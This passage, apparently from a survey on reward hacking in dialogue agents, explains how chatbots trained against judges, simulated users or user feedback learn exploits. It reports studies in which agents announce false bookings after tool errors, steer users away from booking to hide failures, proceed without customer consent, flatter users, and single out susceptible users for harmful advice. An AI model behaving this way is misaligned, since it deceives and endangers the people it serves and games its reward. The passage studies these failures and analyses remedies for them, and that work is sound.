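| Quick booking | 9 | 10 |
| Booking after needless questions | 5 | 8 |
| Honest report of failure | 4 | 3 |

One agent always books a table but asks needless questions, and it averages 5 for satisfaction and 8 for quality. Another books quickly half the time and fails the other half, and it averages 6.5 on both. Training on satisfaction favours the second agent, although customers are better off with the first. This happens even though the satisfaction score ranks the outcomes correctly, with a quick booking first, a slow booking second and a failure last.

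The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or only those that are nearly deterministic. But if the list of policies is finite, a useful and safe substitute reward always exists. This result is more helpful to a developer choosing among a few finished agents than to one whose training can adjust probabilities continuously.

The result shows only that hacking can happen. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a milder definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a score that correlates with quality under the starting model is hackable only if fully optimising it leaves the agent worse than that model. By that standard, a run whose quality peaks and then falls, but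 stays above its starting point, does not count as hacking. Under either definition, training on an imperfect score needs some limit on which policies it can reach or on how hard it optimises.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty is the usual limit. If r is the reward for a whole conversation y and β the weight of the penalty, the best possible policy is proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

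where π₀ is the starting model. Each conversation becomes more likely according to its reward, and a smaller β makes the increase steeper.

Suppose that after a tool error the starting model announces a false booking 1% of the time and otherwise admits the failure, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.4. The formula gives these rates of lying at the end of training:

| β | False confirmations after a tool error |
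|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.04 | More than 99.9% |

The β of 0.04 comes from DeepSeekMath, although dividing rewards by a group's standard deviation changes the penalty's effective strength. A β of 1 nearly prevents the lying, but it would hold back an improvement just as much if it were as rare and as highly rewarded, because the penalty depends on how unusual a conversation is, not on whether it is good.

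The penalty therefore works when the grader's worst errors lie further from the starting model than real improvements do. Random-looking text is one such error. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings that a reward model overrates, and the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would move the model about 13 nats from its starting point while raising the reward by less than 0.03. Fluent false confirmations are much closer to the starting model. If tool errors occur in one conversation in twenty, raising the rate of false confirmations after them from 1% to 50% adds only 0.08 nats to the average distance.

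In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty gave no benefit beyond that of stopping training earlier. The gold score at a given KL distance was the same with or without the penalty, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that reducing the penalty in stages worked better than keeping it fixed, and that periodically replacing the starting model in the penalty with the latest version of the agent worked better still.

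Early stopping lets the agent improve in any direction and ends training near the point where quality peaks. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping when a detector found signs of reward hacking gave better results than a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4. But the score keeps rising after quality peaks, so the developer needs another measure to decide when to stop. Early stopping also fails when the harm begins at the start of training. If lies and good service increase together, average quality may still be rising while more customers are told they have a table when they don't.

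### Ensembles of graders

Using several graders can reduce error in the reward. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If five graders give a reply 9, 9, 9, 8 and 3, the mean is 7.6, the minimum is 3, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 4.9. The last two rules penalise disagreement between graders, so a reply that fools four of the five can still get a low score.

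Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's design with open models and mislabelled a quarter of the training data to imitate disagreement among people. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 replies, scoring by the minimum or the variance rule prevented any decline in gold score, but scoring by the mean did not. With PPO, the two rules alone only reduced the decline, and preventing it also required a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the quality the agent reached. Four or five graders were enough to get these benefits.

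*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real human preferences to compare two kinds of reward model ensemble. In one, the members shared their pretraining, the long first stage of learning from general text. In the other, they were pretrained separately. When used to pick the best of several summaries, a single reward model's choice beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. In reinforcement learning, quality also declined much less often with separate pretraining.

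But all the members shared some faults, and training exploited these. Lists appeared in about 8% of answers in the preference data, but in roughly 50% of the trained assistant's answers. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chances of error.

The score-plus-error model explains both results. Suppose the error has a variance of 1, half of it shared by all graders and half specific to each. Averaging shrinks only the specific half, so five graders leave a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and a thousand still leave about 0.5. The wrong labels in Coste and colleagues' study were random, which tends to make graders disagree. The raters in Eisenstein and colleagues' study had consistent tastes, which every grader learned and then applied to replies unlike any the raters had seen.

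Reward models in an ensemble also need a common zero, because only the differences between a model's own scores are meaningful. Without one, taking the lowest score across the ensemble may just pick the model whose scores run lowest overall. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by training each model to keep its scores centred near zero.

For the booking agent, the choice of graders matters more than their number. Five simulated customers who can't see the booking tool will all give a false confirmation high scores, so their minimum score will be nearly as high as their mean. Replacing one of them with a judge that reads the tool log lowers the minimum.

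## Exploiting the habits of one judge or one simulator

An agent can exploit its grader without saying anything false. A judge may give higher scores to long replies, or a simulated customer may reveal everything when asked one particular question. Training then makes the agent more likely to write long replies or ask that question, whether or not this helps real customers.

### Replies that score well with one judge

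In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The model imitated people instead of serving them, but like many agents, it was trained using GRPO with rewards from a judge. For each conversation, the model wrote 16 candidate replies. The judge compared each reply with what the person had actually said, and gave up to one point for matching the meaning and up to one for including all the relevant information.

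Gandhi and colleagues had checked these criteria against human ratings of 50 replies. Scores from Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the human ratings on intention and style, so they dropped those criteria. They kept meaning and completeness, where the correlations were above 0.5. Claude was too expensive to use in training, so they used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the judge, a small open model whose scores on meaning and completeness had a correlation of more than 0.5 with Claude's.

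For comparison, they also trained models without a judge, by directly raising the probability of the real replies. In one version, the model first wrote private reasoning, which earned more reward the more probable it made the real reply. Two people then compared each model's replies with the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which.

| Training | Judge's score (0 to 2) | Average log-probability of the real reply | Share of comparisons won against the real reply |
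|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | About 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with private reasoning | About 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Probability of the real reply | Not used | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability of the real reply, with private reasoning | Not used | −1.24 | 49.75% |

A model that wrote as naturally as people do would win about half the comparisons. The models trained on the judge's score won none, although that score rose throughout training. Private reasoning raised the score further and made the real replies even less likely, so it helped the model exploit the judge.

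The replies had become far too long. They unnecessarily reaffirmed details of the conversation and asked questions, and they repeated recent turns word for word. Some listed several possible replies in parentheses. The completeness criterion probably encouraged this, because it penalises leaving information out but not adding too much. If each guess has a 30% chance of containing what the person said, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three independent guesses does. The problem was hard to foresee from the 50 rated replies, presumably because an untrained model seldom writes this way.

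Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but other exploits then appeared. A length term blocks one way to get a high score but doesn't fix the judge's other weaknesses.

All of these exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so they depended partly on the small judge's habits. Claude might still have failed as a training judge, because no model in the study had trained against it and learned its weaknesses. A second judge is more clearly useful for testing. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses different judges for training and testing, so a trick raises the test score only if it also works on judges the agent never trained with.

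### Goodbyes and heart reactions

A reward model can pick up misleading habits even from the reactions of real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart reaction that people can give to replies from Meta's AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, and this link was stronger than for thumbs-up reactions.

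The reward model had 8 billion parameters and predicted whether a reply would get a heart, given up to ten earlier turns. It was trained on a million replies, with those that got hearts oversampled to make up a tenth of the total. Its average scores for ten earlier chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates at which users had given those chatbots hearts, but none of the ten had been trained on the score.

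Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They kept the first two weights at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the third. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts from real users | None | +9.7% | +28% |
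| Change in the helpfulness reward model's score | None | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is a rise from about 10 to 12.8 hearts per 10,000 replies. Its 95% interval, roughly 19% to 37%, is well above zero. The interval for the moderate version's gain runs from just under 1% to 19%.

The chatbot learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving because people often give a heart as they end a conversation. Replies containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart, and the reward model learned this association. The chatbot sometimes answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye in turn after turn. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, so a booking agent trained this way could fail to find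 out about a user's nut allergy.

The goodbyes can explain only a small part of the gain in hearts. If replies containing "bye" still got hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the total by about 2%, not 28%. Apart from the goodbyes, the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Real people gave these hearts, so some of the gain may reflect conversations they enjoyed more. But the fall in the helpfulness score suggests that the same training made the chatbot less useful. A change of tone is also harder to measure than the frequency of one word. Han and colleagues used a sentiment classifier and read examples, and they acknowledge that this method could miss subtler changes.

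They did prevent one familiar exploit. Before training, they made sure that the reward model's scores depended little on length, and the chatbot's average reply length then changed by no more than 2%. This kind of check works for a habit that developers already know to look for. (The section on repair covers less obvious patterns that a method called Dynalize found.)

To reduce the goodbyes, Han and colleagues propose a gate of the kind described earlier, which rewards predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two rewards with fixed weights. They expect the helpfulness model to score a goodbye high when the user is leaving and low in the middle of a conversation. They did not test the gate, and in practice they limited the problem by choosing a lower weight. The gate should suppress pointless goodbyes if the helpfulness model does score them low. It would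 do less about a cheerful tone that leaves the helpfulness score above the threshold.

### When the reward is right but the user is too predictable

An outcome check looks safer, since neither length nor cheerfulness can put the right booking in the database. But the check still applies only to the conversations that take place in training. As *MIMESIS* sets out, training an agent π with a fixed simulated user u maximises

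the average of R(conversation), over conversations that π holds with u.

Even if R is always correct, the agent can learn behaviour that succeeds only with u. Suppose the birthday organiser's simulator lists every remaining requirement whenever the agent asks "Is that everything?" An agent that relies on this question will make correct bookings throughout training, then miss the allergy when a real customer just says yes.

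In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of overfitting by changing only how predictable the simulated user was. They trained two 32-billion-parameter agents on customer-service tasks, with a reward computed from the database. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, played the customer in both runs, at a temperature of 0.1 in one and 1.0 in the other.

Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. If p is a token's ordinary probability, then at temperature T the model chooses it with a probability proportional to

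p^(1/T).

Suppose the model simulating a customer chooses one word 60% of the time and another 40% of the time at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.1, it chooses the first word 98% of the time. If a message depends on ten such choices, the most likely version appears 0.6% of the time at 1.0 and 84% of the time at 0.1. An agent therefore gets nearly the same answer each time it asks the low-temperature customer the same question.

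The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more reward and learned faster. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent from the low-temperature run kept its high scores when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer again. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, that agent's scores rose at first and then declined, most sharply on retail tasks, where the decline began after 600 to 700 training steps. The agent from the high-temperature run stayed stable or kept improving with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the other agent.

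The decline with GPT-4.1 is much better evidence that something went wrong than the higher training reward, because the decline began while the agent was still doing well with its own simulator. The reward may be higher simply because a predictable customer is easier to serve. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, but they give no examples, so the mechanism is uncertain. The experiment also used only one alternative customer, itself a language model, so it can't show how much performance either agent would have lost with people.

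The same concern applies to LOGIGEN's main result, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. Training raised success on τ²-bench from 40.7% to 79.5%. The main training run used a temperature of 1.0, which held up better in the comparison, but some of the gain may still be specific to that simulator.

Training with a cooperative customer can teach an agent to act without hearing the customer's consent. Bao and colleagues tested what their retail agents did when the customer's "yes" to a proposed change was inaudible. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with a customer who was always audible, it went ahead 78% of the time, probably because the simulated customer almost always said yes, so waiting for the answer rarely affected the reward. The database check can't detect this habit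 when the customer did agree. But if a real customer said no or had changed her mind, the agent could cancel the wrong order.

Simulated users may also accept the agent's mistakes. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent can exploit this by seeking the simulated user's approval instead of completing the task. It proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users.

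### The same problem in telephone systems

Dialogue-system researchers found this kind of overfitting long before anyone used language models to simulate customers. For *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained three versions of a flight-booking system, each with a different simulated caller. They fitted all three callers to the same 697 recorded conversations between people and booking systems.

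The simplest simulated caller was the 1997 one from the first section, which chose its responses at random. It had no fixed goal, so it could ask for London and later for Paris. The second, designed by Esther Levin and colleagues, followed the usual structure of a conversation more closely. The third, by Olivier Pietquin, also had a goal, a memory and a simple representation of satisfaction.

A program calculated the reward. It gave each system 20 points for filling in and confirming the departure city, destination, date and time, and subtracted one point for each action. Each system trained on 100,000 simulated calls. For testing, Schatzmann and colleagues gave 25 points for each detail the system filled in and 25 more for each it confirmed, minus one point per action.

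The system trained with the simplest simulated caller scored 129.9 when tested with that same caller. This seemed to beat the best of four hand-designed systems, which scored 108.2, but that system was tested with real callers. When tested with Pietquin's simulated caller instead, the trained system scored only 62.9. The two systems trained with better simulated callers still did well when tested with the simplest one.

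All three systems scored about the same with the simplest caller, so testing with that caller alone would have hidden the difference between them. Schatzmann and colleagues concluded that their results cast serious doubt on the common practice of training and testing a system with the same simulated user. The evaluations of RLVER and LOGIGEN still follow this practice.

### More varied users and harder users

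Zeng and colleagues' experiment supports making the simulated user less predictable, and raising its temperature is an easy way to do this. They call this only a first step and also suggest using several models, different personalities, and customers who interrupt or make mistakes.

Training with customers who are merely harder to understand may not help. In the first section's experiment, Bao and colleagues replaced some of the customer's sentences with a note that they were inaudible. They also trained agents with these gaps, at a constant rate of 20% or 40%, a mixture of 0%, 20% and 40%, or a rate that rose gradually from 0% to 40%. The table gives the success rates of their 4-billion-parameter agent on booking tasks and on τ²-bench's retail tasks.

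| Sentences lost in training | Booking, none lost | Booking, 40% lost | Retail, none lost | Retail, 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 74.6% | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 77.1% | 45.1% | 40.2% |
| 40% | 85.9% | 74.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% |
| Mixed | 86.1% | 77.8% | 51.0% | 43.1% |
| Rising | 86.5% | 75.4% | 52.9% | 42.2% |

Training hardly changed success with the partly inaudible customer. The largest gain was 3.2 points, less than the 6.1-point spread among three runs with the same set-up. Training with a constant rate of gaps also lowered the retail agent's success by 7 to 9 points with customers it could hear clearly. The smaller agent showed no reliable gain either, and on booking tasks the mixed and rising schedules lowered its success by 9 to 11 points with customers it could hear clearly.

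This is compatible with Zeng and colleagues' result. A higher temperature changes only how the customer phrases her answers, whereas inaudible sentences remove information from them and leave her habits unchanged. Zeng and colleagues also tested with a new model playing the customer. Bao and colleagues' main tests used the training simulator with various amounts of its speech missing, so they could not have revealed overfitting to that simulator.

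Bao and colleagues also trained for only 80 to 120 steps, while LOGIGEN's agent declined only after several hundred. In a small exploratory study, they trained one agent with a customer simulated by a 20-billion-parameter model and another with a customer simulated by a 120-billion-parameter model. Halfway through training, each agent did better than the other when tested with its own customer, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. By the end, these advantages had disappeared. The differences were within the noise of the tests, so they neither confirm nor rule out overfitting.

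Why practice with gaps failed to help is a separate question. The agents did not simply need to ask more often. An instruction warning that the customer's reply might be incomplete made the booking agents ask five times as often after a gap, but success changed by less than two points. Bao and colleagues also took 150 conversations in which a needed detail seemed to have been lost, and continued each one in several ways. Restoring the missing words raised the reward by 11 points. One request to repeat them recovered 41% of that gain, while asking after every gap recovered only 12%. (A later audit found that many of these conversations had not lost a detail required for the booking. In the 105 that had, one request recovered 25%.)

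The agent therefore has to learn which gaps matter, and GRPO makes this difficult because it gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. If the date is inaudible and the booking fails, the agent becomes less likely to repeat even the sensible things it did beforehand. Bao and colleagues' own method, STAGPO, has the agent write down what the task requires, what is missing and what it has tried. The program then compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation:

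advantage of a turn = advantage of the conversation + (G − average G in that situation) / spread of the task's rewards.

G is the final reward, multiplied by 0.95 for each remaining turn. In the paper's worked example, three attempts reach a point where the agent doesn't know the day of the booking. In two of them, the agent asks for the day and succeeds. In the third, it tries to book without the day and fails. GRPO would give the turn in the third attempt an advantage of −1, and STAGPO gives it −2.09.

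In tests with 40% of sentences inaudible, the smaller booking agent succeeded 72.9% of the time after STAGPO training with a perfectly clear customer, compared with 63.7% after GRPO training with the same customer. Training with the same gaps as in the test raised success to 76.8% for STAGPO and 72.0% for GRPO. The larger agent reached 80.8% after STAGPO training with the clear customer and 81.5% after STAGPO training with gaps. Better credit for individual turns thus accounts for most of the improvement, and practice with gaps added at most a few points to STAGPO's results.

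A simulator's difficulty is also a poor guide to its realism. In MIMESIS's comparison, commercial models made customer service too easy, but small Qwen models without special training for the role made it too hard. The agent that succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people succeeded only about 48% of the time with these Qwen models as customers. With models that MIMESIS and other projects had trained specifically to play users, its success rate was within about 10 points of the human figure. Imitating people has also worked in the cooperative game Overcooked, a simpler setting. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* cites an experiment in which an agent trained with a model of human players learned to coordinate with real people.

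As described earlier, agents trained with MIMESIS outperformed those trained with GPT-5.5. This is evidence for training with more realistic behaviour, but MIMESIS and GPT-5.5 differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of variety. The result is also consistent with Bao and colleagues' finding. Their masks only hid parts of what a cooperative customer said, whereas a customer who changes her requirements or judges by criteria she never mentions gives the agent new situations to handle.

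For a booking agent, a sensible starting point is to sample the simulated customer's replies at a temperature of 1.0, preferably with several models taking turns in the role and at least one more kept for testing. Using several models helps only if their habits differ, just as an ensemble of graders helps only if the graders make different errors. If every simulated customer agrees to every proposal, the agent can still learn to go ahead without waiting for an answer. Some customers should therefore refuse or change their minds, and the outcome check should fail an agent that acts anyway.

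## Flattery, deception and the targeting of susceptible users

Changing the judge or the simulated customer can remove an exploit that depends on one model's habits, but it helps less when the agent raises its score by telling people what they want to hear. Anyone who can't see the booking system is likely to believe a false confirmation, and most people enjoy hearing they were right. Researchers have trained agents on such reactions in two experiments. In one, the agents learned to recognise the users who would reward harmful replies, and treated everyone else well. In the other, the agent couldn't tell who wanted flattery, and it became more agreeable with everyone.

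### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated a service that repeatedly retrains its chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already been safety-trained. In most settings, a copy of the same model played the users.

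In each round, the current agent held new conversations of one or two turns, and the simulated user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The score was an average over the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the user's model gave to each. If the model put 60% on an 8 and 40% on a 9, the reply scored 8.4. The program then labelled the top sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. Most runs sampled 160 conversations per environment, which gives ten of each. (Asking the simulated users for thumbs directly had not worked, because they were bad at reacting only occasionally.)

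The update used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs to compare. It makes the good replies more probable than under the starting model and the bad ones less probable. The updated agent then held the conversations for the next round.

There were four settings, with about 128,000 different openings written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

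| Setting | Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as drinking or theft | Support for giving in | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Any reply that didn't mention the error | To announce a false booking, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
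| Advice | The user is unsure whether to do something risky | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question gives away a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the agent behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. One trained agent told a transplant patient that missing a dose of their anti-rejection drug would make little difference. In the booking setting, a couple asked for a table at a rooftop restaurant for their anniversary. The tool returned an error showing that the reservation system was down, along with an instruction not to give false information, but the agent congratulated the couple on their booking.

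Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour grow in the same way in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Training the models only to imitate the best conversations, a simpler method, led to similar results, but more slowly and less reliably. They therefore attribute the behaviour to the feedback, not to KTO.

### Picking out a small minority

In these runs every user rewarded the harmful reply. That assumption is reasonable for bookings, since no customer can see the tool, but many people who ask for help with drinking would prefer an honest answer. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy training with a mixture of users, some who rewarded encouragement and others who rewarded good advice. The agent also received a short memory of each user, like the notes some chatbots keep about their customers. The memory listed traits such as believing that the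 chatbot's advice is infallible for susceptible users, and described the others as independent.

Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the agent learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and to behave properly with the rest. In one test, the memory described two versions, one independent and one susceptible, of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife and wanted to stop. The agent praised the independent version for recognising the harm and suggested looking for its causes. It advised the susceptible version to yell at his staff and family more often.

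The average ratings that each agent received show the same pattern. They run from 1 to 10.

| Agent | Therapy, susceptible users | Therapy, other users | Booking | Advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Trained on therapy, all users susceptible | 8.6 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Trained on therapy, 2% susceptible | 6.5 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
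| Trained on booking | 3.9 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Trained on advice | 5.7 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| Trained on politics | 4.5 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

The therapy agent trained only on susceptible users did very badly with the others, presumably because it encouraged them too. The agent trained with 2% susceptible users gained with both groups, which is only possible if it treats them differently. The agent trained on giving advice scored 7.7 in the booking column despite having no training on bookings, and Williams and colleagues report that it consistently lied about them. An agent can therefore carry deception learned in one task into others whose own rewards are sound.

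Reviewers worried that the word "gullible" in the memory made targeting too easy, so Williams and colleagues tried less obvious cues, with half of the users susceptible. In one version, the susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the agent learned to target them even faster. In a harder version, there was no memory and the opening messages differed only subtly. The agent struggled to target susceptible users in single-turn conversations but did better with two turns, because it could use the user's response. In the hardest version, the opening messages were identical. The agent couldn't identify its targets reliably in the last two versions, and about 20% of conversations with the other users became harmful, compared with about 75% of those with susceptible users.

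### Were the users built to be exploited?

One could object that the experiment's design guaranteed its result. The booking tool always failed, harmful choices in the advice setting consistently turned out well, and susceptible users in the therapy setting rewarded only encouragement.

Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to find out whether such behaviour can emerge under plausible conditions. Measuring how often it does, they say, would take experiments in real services. They also argue that the 2% result makes the objection less important, because only a few people need to reward harmful advice. Those people may like having their opinions confirmed, give a rating before the consequences arrive, or be unable to see what the agent did. Some may deliberately steer the agent towards harm.

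This reply is partly convincing. For bookings it hardly depends on the 2%, since the customer's ignorance is enough, and the human study by Liang and colleagues showed that real people rate a deceptive chatbot about as highly as an honest one until they learn the outcome. The therapy result is less certain. The susceptible simulated users rewarded encouragement every time, and the memory described them in similar terms. Real people are less consistent and harder to recognise, so an agent might need many more of them to learn the same distinction, though a large service could still have enough.

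Williams and colleagues did not test their agents on real users, partly for ethical reasons. They point instead to work on paid evaluators for evidence about people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used an imperfect reward to train models to answer questions and write programs, and found that the models learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. They then changed the reward so that it favored only correct answers, or programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but the evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. The explanations had not become more convincing, so people often answered that they were unsure. This comparison shows that the training reward, not training in general, made the models misleading.

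Williams and colleagues expect ordinary users to be easier to exploit than paid evaluators, because users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. A model usually has no information about the evaluator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most evaluators share. Flattery has also become a problem outside the laboratory, and in 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because of it, as a later section describes.

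### Safety data and filters

The simplest remedy tried was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of comparisons between better and worse replies. Even when these made up 75% of the training examples, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting changed little. The safety examples taught the agent how to answer the people in those collections, but the other examples still rewarded it for encouraging susceptible users.

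GPT-4o-mini also read the conversations and removed harmful ones before each update. One version of this filter used a general instruction, another used a list of principles, and a third rated harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. A fourth used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining their advantages didn't help.

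The booking setting should have been the filter's easiest case, because the filter had access to the tool log and its instructions counted hiding an error from the user as deception. The false confirmations stopped, but the agent learned to talk people out of booking instead. In one example, a user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring, and the tool failed. An agent trained without the filter invented ticket details and a price. The agent trained with the filter did not mention the error. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

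That reply would also pass the truthfulness gate proposed earlier for the birthday organiser's agent, because nothing in it is false. A stricter gate would require the agent to tell the user whenever the tool returns an error. A program can detect the error, so the judge would only have to decide whether the agent's message discloses it, which is easier than judging whether the agent is being manipulative. Williams and colleagues did not test such a rule. An agent might satisfy it with a vague half-sentence, so the judge would need to check that the user could understand from the message that she has no booking.

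Filtering failed for a different reason in the therapy and politics settings. GPT-4o-mini recognised most of the openly harmful conversations there, and those that remained were only borderline, but the agent still learned to give openly harmful replies. This is likely because the slightly more encouraging replies in the borderline conversations tended to get higher ratings, so the agent learned to be more encouraging and went further than any of its training examples.

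### An agent that can't see what users want

In RLVER, the reward is the simulated user's final mood, and the agent never sees the user's hidden intention. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that 123 of the 500 user profiles published by Wang and colleagues (24.6%) describe users who privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. To find out what the agent learns from these validation-seekers, Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on mixtures in which they made up 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% of users.

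They carried out ten runs of 12,800 conversations each. They divided every advantage by the same fixed number instead of by its group's standard deviation, so a given difference in reward had the same effect in every run.

The test used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had found half of the posters at fault and cleared the other half. The agent wrote one reply to each post, and two judge models from different families recorded whether the reply endorsed the poster. A reply counted as endorsing if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault. To check the judges, two people labelled 150 of the replies. Where the two people gave the same label, the judges matched it at least 96% of the time. The judges also rarely mistook kindness for endorsement. They marked only 7 of 52 warm replies that named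 the poster's fault as endorsing.

The untrained model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. After training without validation-seekers, the rate was between 34% and 36%. It rose with validation-seekers' share of the simulated users, by 3.1 points per ten percentage points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other. RLVER's own mixture of users was enough to raise the rate.

Asking for honesty didn't help. Some versions of the posts ended with a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly". In the runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11.1 points when the post included such a request and by 12.7 points when it didn't, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Even before training, the request had only a small effect, lowering the model's endorsement rate by less than four points.

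Agents trained with more validation-seekers also moved further from the starting model in KL distance, but Zhang and colleagues found that distance alone could not explain the change in endorsement. At the same distance, agents trained with more validation-seekers endorsed more. Among agents trained without them, endorsement changed by no more than three points at any distance.

The effect persisted when the reward was a rating from an outside judge instead of the simulated user's mood. The judge saw neither the user's profile nor the mood score, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. With this reward, raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% increased endorsement of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty by 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 points for the original reward. The judge could still read the user's messages, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with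 the mood scores. A user who gets the answer she wanted writes happier messages, which are likely to lead the judge to conclude that the agent did well. Using a grader outside the conversation is therefore not enough to remove the user's wishes from the reward.

### A lower threshold with the same discrimination

An agent might endorse more people at fault because it has become worse at recognising fault or readier to endorse anyone. Signal-detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each post gives the agent an impression of how blameless the poster is, and that the agent endorses the poster if the impression passes a threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the impressions of blameless and at-fault posters, and the criterion is the position of the threshold.

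Let H be the share of blameless posters whom the agent endorses, and F the share of at-fault posters. If z turns a share into the matching point on a normal distribution, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1, then

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

The untrained model endorsed 61% of blameless posters and 34% of those at fault, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0.28 + 0.41 = 0.69 and a criterion (c) of 0.07. If the model had lost its ability to tell the two groups apart in training but still endorsed 61% of blameless posters, its endorsement rate for those at fault would also have risen to 61%, and d′ would be zero.

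Training instead lowered the agents' threshold for endorsing posters, whether blameless or at fault. The agents could still tell the two groups apart as well as before. According to one judge, for every 50 points added to the share of validation-seekers, the threshold (c) fell by 0.46 and the ability to tell the groups apart (d′) rose by 0.12. Starting from the untrained model, these changes would bring endorsement to about 79% of blameless posters and 50% of those at fault. The other judge recorded a larger fall in c, of 0.69, and no clear change in d′.

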